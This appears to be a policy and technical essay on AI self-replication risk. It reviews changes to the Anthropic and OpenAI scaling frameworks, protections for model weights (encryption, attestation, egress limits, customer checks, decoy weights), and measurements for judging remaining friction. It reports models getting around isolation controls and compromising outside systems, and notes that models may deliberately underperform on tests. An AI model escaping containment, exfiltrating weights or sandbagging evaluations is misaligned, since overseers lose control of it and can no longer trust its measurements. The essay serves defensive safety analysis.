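Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to May 2026. Air and colleagues trace how these versions treat autonomous replication. At first, the ability to replicate autonomously was one of the capabilities that would trigger ASL-3, a set of stricter rules for protecting and releasing models. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those rules. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

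Anthropic's summaries of the three later versions don't mention bringing it back. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research, 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over external reviews, and 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Replication also isn't among the three main threats in the August 2026 risk report, which are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post.

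*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also criticises the 2024 change for replacing "containment", which covers a model copying itself out as well as a thief taking it, with security against theft alone. The distinction matters less if the same measures stop both, but a model already working inside the company may have access that an outside thief lacks.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a Research Category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for a Tracked Category. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer delays a release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects to defending only against threats that can be described in detail, particularly for autonomous replication.

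The companies' approach is defensible, because replication is a means of causing harm and a company may prefer to set thresholds for the harm itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers part of the danger by including evasion of a developer's controls in its definition of loss of control. But a company without a replication threshold has no fixed point at which better installation skills require it to act.

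In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. When OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

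The case for measuring friction depends on somebody acting on a bad result. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has since made it clearer that it remains free to pause, but whether it does so depends on the company's judgement at the time.

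### Barriers built on purpose

A company can encrypt a model's weights and give the key only to particular chips, which decrypt the weights inside protected memory. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't run it, however good they are at installing software. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses tying a model to particular devices in this way.

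The main weakness of encrypting the weights is that an attacker who extracts a decrypted copy once can share it, and the encryption then protects nothing. Encryption also doesn't stop an insider, or an agent, from using the model on the approved chips. Some data-centre GPUs already have protected memory, so the basic method exists, but it's harder to use across a large cluster where engineers constantly change the model and its software.

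**Attestation** lets a chip prove what software is running before it receives the key to the model weights. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its software, and the chip signs the fingerprint. A separate key server releases the key to the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on an approved list. A thief's copy of vLLM would fail this check even if installed perfectly.

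Attestation doesn't show whether an approved program has a security flaw or whether an authorised person is using it for a forbidden purpose. A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract the signing key. Using attestation to enforce rules between countries is harder still, because each side must trust hardware that the other controls. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, so the checks would have to cover small data centres too.

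Limits on outbound data slow the theft of model weights. If 1 TB of weights can leave a network at only 10 GB a day, copying them takes 100 days, or 25 days if the thief first quantizes them to a quarter of the size. Companies can set such limits with ordinary network equipment, but they also have to send answers to their customers. At about 4 bytes per token, 10 GB a day allows only 2.5 billion tokens a day, which may be too little for a popular service. Answers therefore need a separate route, with checks that nobody is hiding weights in them.

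OpenAI goes further during training and cuts off internet access entirely. 日本時事新聞 reports that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These barriers can also fail. In the case Anthropic discovered in August, somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

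Customer checks make it harder to rent hardware anonymously. A cloud provider can verify who a customer is, ask what a large order is for, and look for one person using several accounts. These checks are technically simple, but they work poorly if a customer turned away by one company can go to another with looser rules. They also don't stop people who use stolen accounts or own their GPUs. METR assumed in its rogue-replication scenario that agents could find ways to buy computing power without a legal identity.

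Once a model's weights are public, customer checks are the only one of these barriers that still has much effect. Encryption and attestation can't protect a file that anyone can download unencrypted, and limiting how fast it leaves the company is pointless. But people who want to run a large public model still need hardware, and most have to rent it. Customer checks do little to restrict models small enough for a gaming card, because people can run those without renting hardware.

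Developers can also build something close to friction into their own systems. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 would allow employees' computers to run only approved software. An unapproved inference server wouldn't start, even if its versions all matched. Access to the weights would be temporary and require a colleague's approval, a physical security key and a written reason. The company also planned to plant fake weights that only an intruder would have reason to open.

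Fake weights have an advantage over failed installations as a warning, because even a skilled intruder who makes no technical mistakes may trigger the alarm. But Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard has to stop.

These barriers cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This expense falls mainly on the company whose models create the risk, unlike the burden of friction.

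### Keeping software awkward on purpose

Deliberately preserving friction, for example by publishing weights in an inconvenient format or discouraging one-command installers, would mostly hurt honest users. If an extra step takes two hours, and 100,000 honest users and 100 misusers have to complete it, honest users lose 200,000 hours in total while misusers lose 200.

Even those 200 hours are probably an overestimate of the protection. Standard tools are mostly open source, so one person can remove the extra step and publish the result, leaving later misusers with almost no extra work. Honest users may still have to do the extra step, because many employers allow only official software.

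Defenders would lose time as well. Researchers who look for flaws in models or measure self-replication have to install the same software as attackers. If updates are difficult, people who run servers will put them off, and old security flaws will stay unpatched longer. That could give a self-replicating agent more machines to break into.

A company has a better case for keeping its own server program private, because a thief who takes only the weights would have more to rebuild, while the company's staff already have a working copy and lose little from the secrecy. But this protection disappears if the thief copies the program too, so it makes more sense as a small extra than as something a safety plan relies on.

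### Signs that the margin has gone

Anyone who counts friction as a partial safety margin needs to know when to stop counting it. The thresholds below are rough, but each measurement would test a place where some friction may remain.

| Measurement | Known result | Sign that little friction is left |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent gets a popular model running on randomly chosen machines | 83% on matched machines; no test on random ones | Above 90% without human help |
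| The smallest open-weight model that can complete every step of replication alone | Qwen3.6-27B in 33% of Palisade's runs on data-centre GPUs; none with 30 billion parameters or fewer in Anthropic's test on simulated Android devices | A model that fits on a gaming card does it reliably in both settings |
| Success after full access as copies make further copies | Fell from 30% to 7% over three rounds | No drop between rounds |
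| Time for an agent to run a private model without its maker's server program | No published test | Less than a day |
| Delay before a new model runs at a usable speed on another maker's chips | About a week for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD | Less than a day for most new models |

The most useful test would probably be to have an agent try to run a private model, because friction is most likely to provide protection when weights are stolen. A developer could do this safely with one of its own retired models. It would give the agent the weights and a suitable machine on an isolated network, but not the company's server program or internal instructions, and record how long the agent takes to get correct answers. A second trial with the server program included would show how much protection is lost when a thief takes the program along with the weights.

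The testers should use the best agent available, allow it many attempts and keep the logs, so that they can tell bad luck from a fault that stops every attempt. They should also record how many failures the company's monitoring detects, because the value of the delay depends on that number. Even if the agent performs poorly, that wouldn't prove that the friction is real. Models may deliberately underperform on tests, a behavior OpenAI lists as a separate research category, and an agent that did so would make the margin look larger than it is.
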